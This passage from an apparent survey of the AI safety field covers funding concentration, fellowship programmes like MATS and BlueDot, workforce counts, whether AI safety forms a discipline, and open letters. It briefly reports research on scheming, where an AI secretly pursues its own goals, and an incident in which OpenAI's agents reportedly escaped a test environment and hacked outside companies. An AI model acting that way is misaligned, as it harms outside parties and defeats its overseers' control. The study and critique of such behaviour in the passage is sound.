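The dataset's compiler concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That year Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and other countries followed. Funding from the eight government funders in the dataset totals about $339 million. The largest are the British institute ($159 million), the British research agency ARIA ($74 million) and Canada's institute ($36.5 million).

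The claim is plausible for 2023, but governments did not keep the lead. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The 2025 commitments alone exceed the government funding that the dataset records for any year. They also exceed the $335 million that it records from all funders between 2024 and mid-2026, so the dataset must have missed much of what the largest funder gave.

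Government money is also spent differently, with much of it paying for the institutes' own staff. The dataset lists the whole Canadian and Australian budgets under "evaluations", the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Some government money reaches outside researchers. The British institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for one year's work, far more than most of the Future of Life Institute's grantees had in 2015.

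Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, argues that philanthropy still has to act first because governments move slowly. In Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he adds that the state institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that people trained with private money could later work for regulators. He is defending his own organisation's role, but the record since 2023 mostly supports his claim that governments move slowly.

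### Dependence on one donor

Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects publicly, lists the private funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), with its best guesses at what they give. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient's own because it includes a second fund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
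| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

On these numbers, Coefficient's share falls from about 72% to about 54%. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so the field depends on him more than Coefficient's share suggests. The fall also depends on funding from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

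When a field has one main donor, people whom that donor turns down have few other sources of funding. The Long-Term Future Fund used to be one. It made small grants to newcomers, including Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the testing organisation Apollo Research. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and a smaller fund replaced it. Donors can also change their minds about a researcher, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in October 2026. It publicly withdrew a recommended grant because it found the researcher's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". The fund may have had good reason, but its decision could make other applicants more careful about what they say in public.

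Few people make these funding decisions. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI teams, or over $20 million per person in 2026. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation. The faster process is a relief for applicants who used to wait months, but it leaves fewer people in a position to spot a bad grant.

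Coefficient has responded by seeking more donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. It changed its name partly to show that it wanted to work with more donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the new structure, in which donors can join a fund for a single cause such as AI safety. However, the most likely new donors own shares in AI companies. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but The Next Web objected that founders' shares, employees' shares and company budgets all come from "the same handful of companies". In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the equity to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant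 to leave it with no stake in firms its policy work might affect, though its donors may still have one.

### From a reading group to a job

Adam Kaufman thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but did not expect it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the student AI safety team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. At one of the team's retreats he talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and spent it at Redwood. He took time off from his degree and stayed on as an employee.

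His story appears in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which acknowledges that its examples were chosen to show the programmes at their best. Coefficient funds university groups, MATS and Redwood, so one funder supports every stage of this route. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked to name, without prompting, the four main influences on their careers, 25% named a university group and 20% named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. About 60% named at least one programme that Coefficient's team was funding. But the team had found some respondents through those programmes, and people may overstate a programme's influence when its funder is asking.

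Students with no group nearby can take an online course. BlueDot Impact's courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. BlueDot started as reading groups in Cambridge in 2021, taught 400 people in its first course the next year, and has now taught more than 10,000, according to its *About us* page. In 2025 Coefficient gave it $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot has since started making grants itself. By November 2026 it had made 1,276, averaging about $7,000 each, and people who want to leave another career can ask for up to $200,000.

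MATS is much harder to get into. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, according to its analysis of its own admissions (MATS 2026). A language model screened and scored the applications, about 600 people went on to apply to particular mentors, and about 120 received offers, or one in 18 applicants. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 878 applicants three intakes earlier. The policy side is smaller, with GovAI taking a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025.

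MATS does not select applicants very accurately. Application materials explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated participants, depending on the cohort. A commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Some of the applicants MATS rejects are therefore probably as good as some of those it accepts.

By MATS's count, 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation. The earlier *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of scholars who stayed for the extra phase were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Data on costs is much harder to find than data on placements, so people outside a programme can't work out how much it spends to produce one researcher.

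### What a placement rate cannot show

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 of these programmes and found that none had published a comparison with people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The best-funded programmes tended to disclose least. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full.

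BlueDot's headline claim is that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". BlueDot does not define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. If it applied to all 10,000 people BlueDot has trained, 25% would be 2,500 roles, more than twice the number of people in the fullest count of the field in 2025. Either the term includes many roles outside AI safety or the 25% describes a smaller group, such as graduates who answered a survey.

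MATS publishes more than most, but its figures still need careful reading. MATS (2026) analysed 106 replies to an alumni survey from the previous year. Its tables show about 95% of respondents working at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a leading AI company, so the two categories must overlap heavily. The survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Respondents named better research skills more often than any other single benefit of the programme, but they named a stronger CV, new contacts and a mentor's reference, taken together, more than twice as often. Someone who mainly gained a reference may already have been able to do the job.

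Thomas-Walters points out that a placement enlarges the field only if the graduate would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone as good. In one MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field on their own.

To address this, she proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, a method that would also have tested the 2015 research grants. The main outcome would be whether they were working full-time in the field eighteen months later. The programmes already have their applicants' scores, and LinkedIn shows most of the outcomes. Single cohorts are too small for a reliable answer, so programmes would have to pool their records and get applicants' consent or another legal basis for using them.

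Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied that its main goal is to get strong people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have entered it eventually. He also said that Coefficient Giving has evaluated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. Speed is a fair goal, and researchers could measure it by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants take to find a first job. Kidd also objected to admitting people by lottery, because mentors are unpaid and scarce and will not take fellows they did not choose. This objection is stronger, but it does not apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which only looks back at past intakes.

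Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected that the top three participants in a cohort may achieve more than all the rest combined, and that comparing applicants just above and below the admission cut-off doesn't measure the effect on those top participants. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody has the data to settle this. Shortly after the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and it plans a comparison group for its next cohort.

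### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed headcount uses full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count two half-time workers as one. Its author estimated that the field had about 300 technical FTEs and 100 in governance, policy and advocacy in 2022, and about 600 and 500 respectively in September 2025. Technical staff therefore doubled in about three years, growing by an average of 26% a year (2^(1/3) − 1).

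| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Other | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| All | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

A curve fitted to technical FTEs since 2010 gives a lower growth rate, 21% a year. The 71% figure is more doubtful. In the 2025 list, 294 of the 489 non-technical FTEs are at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of these organisations had grown, but the earlier count probably missed others, so part of the apparent growth probably comes from a more complete list.

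The author made the count by searching for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visiting their websites, and estimating how many staff each had and what fraction worked on AI safety. The count is closer to the number of people at AI safety organisations than to the number of people doing the work. It leaves out academics who study the same problems under another name, and readers thought it had missed many Chinese institutes. It also overcounts in places. Apart Research, a training organisation, appears twice in the technical list, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre credited with 25 full-time-equivalent staff thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged in the count.

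Safety staff at AI companies are the hardest to count from outside. The list gives Anthropic 40 full-time-equivalent technical staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, but one reader thought DeepMind had more than 40.

The only figure for 2026 is a looser one from BlueDot Impact, which says that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well but doesn't explain how it counted. Growth of 21% to 26% would put the technical total at roughly 750 by late 2026. That estimate could easily be too low, because Coefficient's budget is about six times what it was in 2024.

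### More graduates than mentors or posts

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If the field as counted grew by 40% from its 2025 level, it would add about 440 posts, or one for every five fellows. The real odds are better because some people complete two or three fellowships, others return to their degrees, and the count leaves out many posts at universities and companies. Even so, there is little sign of a shortage of junior researchers in these numbers.

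In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior people to supervise new staff. Organisations with this shortage hire only people who need almost no supervision, however much money they have, so juniors never get the experience they need to become senior. AI is making this worse. Interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because experienced engineers could hand that work to AI systems and spot the mistakes, while juniors often accepted bad code.

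MATS proposes that mentors write standard evaluations of their fellows, that technical fellows practise on large shared codebases, and that policy fellows spend time inside government offices. These changes would help employers choose among graduates, but they would add supervisors only slowly, as today's fellows gain experience.

Coefficient Giving disagrees that there is a surplus of people. It says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it is encouraging its grantees to expand and seeding new organisations. This is compatible with what MATS heard if the people in short supply are those who can lead a project. Coefficient's view is harder to reconcile with the advice in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many people about to join the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining groups that build up the field. Those groups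 would also need mentors, and would compete for the same few mentors.

### Graduates who join the companies

Some graduates go on to make AI more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 report based on a survey that 46% of alumni answered, lists three who said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model most of its general ability, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was helping start-ups that aim to improve safety. The survey may have missed others, because people who had left safety research had less reason to answer.

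Many more join the companies' safety teams, and the programmes count this as a success. BlueDot advertises that hiring managers "at all the major AI companies" recruit from its community. A good argument for working there is that, according to MATS's interviews, only people inside a leading company can study how to build a safety measure into a commercial model without making the model worse at something else. But a good safety team also helps a company sell its product, and the team's members depend on the company for pay and for access to its models.

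Higher pay also draws staff to the AI companies. The head of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it had lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for three or four times their salaries. Coefficient now encourages grantees to offer higher salaries. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million to start and expand AI safety organisations. It hopes that many of the founders will come from the staff of the AI companies, though the companies can then hire replacements from the next class of fellows.

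## Judging whether AI safety has become an academic discipline

Training programmes can supply a field with researchers without making it a discipline. The difference matters to anyone deciding how far to trust an AI safety expert. A government that consults a geologist can rely on universities that trained the person and on rival geologists who have checked the work. An outsider can look for a similar system in AI safety by asking five questions:

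- Do its researchers agree on what they study?
- Does it have journals or conferences where independent reviewers decide what to publish?
- Do universities employ people to do it?
- Do its researchers agree on what counts as good evidence?
- Do people outside the founding network use the results and check them?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini call any recognisably cohesive community of researchers a discipline, though they accept that some readers reserve the word for fields with their own university departments. AI safety easily meets their looser definition. The five questions set a higher standard, but a field could meet it without having any departments of its own.

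### What the subject is

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish between the definition of AI safety people give when asked and the one they apply in practice. Many AI safety researchers would probably say that their field tries to prevent harm from AI, but in practice they often mean something narrower. The stated reason for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, is that misaligned AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization". In 2021, researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined safety research as work on making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". If the field is about catastrophe, research on privacy or biased hiring is marginal at best.

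Others treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which has established methods for finding hazards and estimating how likely they are. That definition is too narrow because it would exclude Bostrom's philosophical arguments that an AI might seek power, although the field grew out of them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two arguments for the simple definition of AI safety as harm prevention. First, it explains why the field's research belongs together. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contains, and researchers use much the same methods to study both. Second, the definition should reduce harm, because funders and governments would choose projects by how much harm they prevent. They would favour work on catastrophes only if it prevented more harm than other work.

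The evidence about usage consists of selected quotations, which show that prominent researchers and organisations use the narrow meaning, but not how common it is. The practical argument has a bigger weakness. It depends on being able to compare the harm prevented by auditing a hiring program with the harm prevented by research on an AI that nobody has built. Open Philanthropy found formal calculations of this kind less informative for catastrophic risks. Without them, people fall back on their existing views about which harms matter most, and those views divide the two camps.

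Other writers define AI safety differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, limit it to unintended harm when nobody is attacking the system. *Whose Safety?* (2026) includes deliberate misuse but classes most work on social bias as ethics. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that AI companies' safety frameworks are about security, because they enforce limits the developer chose and don't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

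Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term that lets groups work together without agreeing on its exact meaning. This helps build coalitions but makes the field harder to measure, because anyone counting papers must first choose a definition. *Whose Safety?*, for example, acknowledges that its finding that research on race counts as ethics is "partly true by construction".

### How separate are safety and ethics?

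In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure the split between the two fields. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on AI, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

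The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper's score was the share of its keyword matches that were safety terms, so 1 meant purely safety, 0 meant purely ethics, and anything in between was mixed. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. Authors got scores in the same way from all their papers. Some keywords could have gone on either list. "Meaningful human control", for example, counts as ethics, although loss of control is a central worry in AI safety.

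Roytburg and Miller then linked people who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of the links among the remaining 4,564 authors, 83.1% joined two people in the same category. This is a share of co-author links, not of researchers, and it does not measure whether researchers on one side read or cite the other.

Of these authors, 51% were mixed, so the 83.1% figure depends heavily on how the analysis treated them. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as collaboration between people who focus exclusively on safety or on ethics, but their own labels rule this out. An author is purely safety only if all of that author's papers are safety papers, and purely ethics only if all are ethics papers, so a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can't have shared a paper in the collection. Every link between the camps must involve at least one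 mixed author.

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. If every author belongs to one of these two camps and *C* is the number of links between them, there are 0.735/0.265 × *C*, or 2.77*C*, links within safety and 0.682/0.318 × *C*, or 2.14*C*, within ethics. The share of all links that fall within a camp is then 4.92/5.92, or 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have put each author who published on both subjects in the nearer camp. The headline figure is compatible with half of the researchers having published on both.

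Some of the agreement is also automatic, because when two people write a paper together, its keywords count towards both their scores and push them towards the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this overlap, so the check can't correct for it.

Their other measurements show a milder split. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected at that distance, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is 52.9% even with shuffled labels, so it is weak evidence that the connection is unusually fragile. The camps are divided, but the 83.1% figure probably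 exaggerates how much.

### Where researchers publish

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that AI safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety. They took 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, whose proceedings began in 2018. Safety had no such conferences, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and found another 1,397 by going through the output of 35 organisations and individual researchers.

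However, safety researchers publish in peer-reviewed venues. All the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety research came from conference proceedings, most of them from general conferences on AI or language processing. The combined number of safety and ethics papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024.

Two newer venues are more specialised. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds an annual conference on AI safety and ethics, and the proceedings of its second meeting, in 2026, include the paper by Roytburg and Miller. The Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected authors to submit papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October, has a much narrower focus on designing superintelligent AI that shares human values. For now, it is unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or effects on society. It also excludes tests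 of dangerous capabilities without a theoretical advance, although such tests are a large part of safety organisations' work. One commenter on *an alignment journal coming soon*, a discussion of the plan, thought "theoretical AI safety" described the scope better than "alignment".

The dispute about definitions therefore also affects whether AI safety counts as an academic discipline. Research on preventing harm from AI in general has had its own peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, but the first journal for the narrower field of preventing catastrophe is only just starting.

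### Who employs them

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. The Alignment Journal's editors and advisers include professors at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Toronto and University College London, in subjects such as computer science, statistics, neuroscience and mathematics.

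Universities mostly appoint AI safety researchers as members of other disciplines. One advantage is that a statistician who works on AI safety still has to satisfy other statisticians. But a department can also replace a safety researcher with someone who studies something else. Some of the professors also work for the companies whose systems they study. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a professor at Toronto and works on OpenAI's safety team, and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford leads a team at Google DeepMind.

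Nobody has a good count of academic posts in AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, 70.9% of whom worked in academia. But the survey recruited mainly through IASEAI's conference and contacted attendees who had published or held senior positions, which favours academics.

Universities also struggle to compete with companies. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers believe they need a company job to study the best models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics. University institutes can close too, as the Future of Humanity Institute did.

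### The network that built the field

In April 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday. Ahmed had presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, where the co-authors were colleagues. They asked how the people around AI safety form and maintain a community that produces its own knowledge. Their method was qualitative. They traced the origins of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety as ideas, then examined four "sites" where members of the community meet, argue and recruit:

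- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- research papers
- prize competitions

They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student chooses a career to reduce AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers that other members posted on the same forums. The four sites can easily reinforce each other. A forecast that powerful AI is near makes the research seem urgent, the forums circulate both, and a prize draws newcomers to questions its sponsors chose.

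Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have become one epistemic community. Its members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so its ideas keep reaching people who make decisions about AI. They argue that moral convictions and factual claims are closely mixed in this community, and that nobody can properly evaluate the claims without understanding the convictions.

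The study gives a convincing account of how someone enters the community and why they might stay. It is less useful for judging whether the community is unusually closed, since physicists also train their own successors, share preprints and award each other prizes, and Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study parallel communities in depth. The community is also smaller than the research area. Roytburg and Miller's collection has 9,634 authors whose papers are all about safety, several times as many people as the fullest count of staff at safety organisations. Their keywords cover ordinary robustness work, so many of these authors may have no connection with the forums.

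A sociology paper presented in August 2026, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, takes a more favourable view of the field's vagueness. Its analysis of safety experiments, collaborations and job advertisements found that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. The paper describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, non-profits and governments, and denies that the field's ambiguities are signs of immaturity. If that is right, the field might even lose something by becoming an ordinary discipline. But people who exchange research across institutions still need a way to find out which of it is wrong.

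### Speed or independent checking

Many AI safety researchers publish first, and sometimes only, on preprint servers or on forums such as LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which matters as much in frontier AI as three years would elsewhere. Anyone can read the posts, and the discussions are often detailed and quick. Formal peer review in computer science is also worse than its reputation suggests, since overworked reviewers increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT.

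The argument against the forums is that chance or friendship largely determines who criticises the work. Joining the Alignment Forum requires the trust of existing members, and working professionally on alignment is not enough. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Language-processing researchers complain that, as a result, newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, keep rediscovering existing methods.

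A group of researchers made a similar criticism of work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compared it with experiments of fifty years ago that tried to teach apes language, in which researchers who hoped for a result read too much into what they saw. The critics noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

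Publishing from inside a company can be worse. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and commented mostly on appearances. A former researcher there said that optimistic claims about AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Forum posts do not go through that review. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and also funds much of the field that the article criticises, so the criticism does not come from a rival camp.

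Speed is a good reason to post a paper early but a poor reason to skip review, since researchers can post first and submit later. The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a public preprint before they submit. *An Alignment journal: features and policies* says that forum feedback often lacks deep expert review for all but the most popular work. The journal's founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. In a trial at a 2025 conference, reviews and a summary cost about $850 a paper. The founders worry that outsiders may see the payments as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". The worry has some basis, because the journal's philanthropic backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

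Even good peer review might not be enough. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that mainstream AI researchers show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers must show what it will not do in the worst case. A success rate of 99.9% would be excellent for most software, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme for journals, funders and laboratories, and four levels of disclosure for dangerous or commercially sensitive material. The code would make safety claims easier to audit, but it would not certify any system as safe.

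In a pilot, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs from 0% to 27.8%, and Navaie did the scoring alone. The test is also harsh, because a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite someone else's replication of it. A fairer test would check two years later whether anyone had tried to replicate the result.

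Researchers also disagree about which kinds of evidence to collect. Bo and colleagues found general support for studies of how AI affects people, but technical researchers valued such studies less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Only 32 of the 93 respondents were technical, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain. One interviewee complained that "People have this obsession with a single metric", such as a harm score from 0 to 100 with no good reason to think it measures harm.

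### What outsiders use and check

The field's most widely used result is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the Alignment Journal credits to its adviser Paul Christiano. People compare a model's answers, and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. AI companies use this method to train commercial chatbots, but it also makes the chatbots more useful and therefore easier to sell, so its use does not show that the companies accepted the argument about catastrophic risk.

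Outsiders can check mathematical results most easily. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems and points them to the AI Safety Formalization Atlas. The atlas collects proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and gives verdicts on proposed solutions to the paper's problems. A mathematician with no contacts in AI safety can therefore find out whether a proof is correct. Checking the proof cannot establish whether the theorem's assumptions fit any AI system that somebody will build, which is usually more doubtful than whether the proof is correct.

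Experimental results are harder for outsiders to check. Critics can reread the papers, as those who questioned the research on scheming did, but repeating an experiment may require access to a model that a company controls.

### Bringing safety and ethics together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways AI ethics and AI safety researchers deal with each other. They attack each other, ignore each other, share a conference while talking past each other, or look for common ground while stating openly where they disagree. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend the last and suggest starting with shared problems instead of trying to merge the communities or their values. They compared 3,550 titles and abstracts and found that ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety researchers try to anticipate the risks of more capable systems. Both groups worry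 about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Roytburg and Miller propose a test that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats social groups fairly. They want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. They also suggest that auditors use interpretability tools to look for bias, and that safety researchers borrow methods from ethics for involving the public in choosing the values an AI system should follow. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would go further by having AI companies stop running separate ethics and safety teams, and having funders support work that does not present itself as reducing catastrophic risk.

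Sharing tools looks like the most promising of these ideas, because each side gains something without accepting the other's priorities. Compulsory co-authorship could easily produce co-authors who don't really collaborate, much as grant programmes attract relabelled projects. The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely about how to divide a limited budget, and none of the proposals settles that. The split also persists in existing venues. According to Roytburg and Miller, even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

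### A verdict on each test

| Test | Verdict in late 2026 | What would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed subject matter | Fails: researchers disagree about whether present harms, misuse and security belong | Journals, funders and governments adopting the same definition |
| Peer-reviewed venues | Passes on the broad definition, only beginning to on the narrow one | Several years of openly submitted papers in a specialist journal |
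| University posts | Passes for individual researchers, mostly inside other disciplines | Universities creating permanent posts in AI safety as such |
| Shared standards of evidence | Fails: proposals exist, but no common practice | Journals and laboratories adopting a code and applying it to their own work |
| Outside use and checking | Partly passes: outsiders use some methods and can check proofs, but rarely repeat experiments | Independent teams repeating the best-known experiments, including those on scheming |

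## Writing an open letter and gathering signatures

An open letter is cheap to produce, and it looks like a quick way for people who cannot repeat a field's experiments to find out what its scientists believe. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute learned that a mild letter about research priorities could make a subject respectable and help bring in money. Since then, the institute and others have used letters to ask for much more, up to a ban on superintelligence.

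### How organisers put a letter together

Organisers have to decide what the signatories will assert and what action they will request. The Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 makes an alarming claim but requests nothing specific. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is milder about the danger, but it asks a particular government for a specific kind of help.

A few people usually write the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the pause letter of March 2023 after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute worked with a coalition on the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, describes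 several drafting workshops and a meeting in New Orleans where the coalition ratified the text. Drafting with a coalition takes longer, but a trade union that has argued over the wording is more likely to use the text afterwards.

Early signatories attract later ones, so organisers recruit the first ones in private. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates told Struckman and Kupiec that the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. He signed anyway, partly because he expected a letter with those leading signatories to reach the public.

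The organisers then have to check the names. The Future of Life Institute now confirms each signatory's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review every entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly declared that they signed. When signatures are anonymous, readers have to trust the organisers that the signatories exist and work where they say they do. On the day the letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, akrolsmir (2026) copied a list of its 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous.

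Organisers also choose when to publish. Russell presented the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons to the people it was meant to recruit, at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. The pause letter came out soon after GPT-4. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The organisers had probably started before that, since they had to collect more than 1,100 names, but the incident made their warning much easier to believe.

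### Seven letters compared

The Future of Life Institute organised five of the seven main letters since mid-2015, so the letters are less independent of each other than their varied signatories suggest.

| Letter | Organiser | Request | Signatories | Immediate result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | A global ban on offensive autonomous weapons | About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers by 2020 | More attention at UN arms talks, but no ban |
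| Asilomar AI principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | General standards for developing AI | Several thousand AI researchers | More than a dozen other sets of principles |
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments", March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk | Wide debate, but no agreed pause |
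| Statement on AI risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | About 600, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Company heads publicly acknowledged the risk |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | More than 800 at launch, later 134,015 | A broad coalition, but no prohibition |
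| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Future of Life Institute, with a coalition | 33 principles, some of them proposals for laws | More than 40 organisations and over 100 individuals | A shared platform for campaigners |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for tools that could slow AI development | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |

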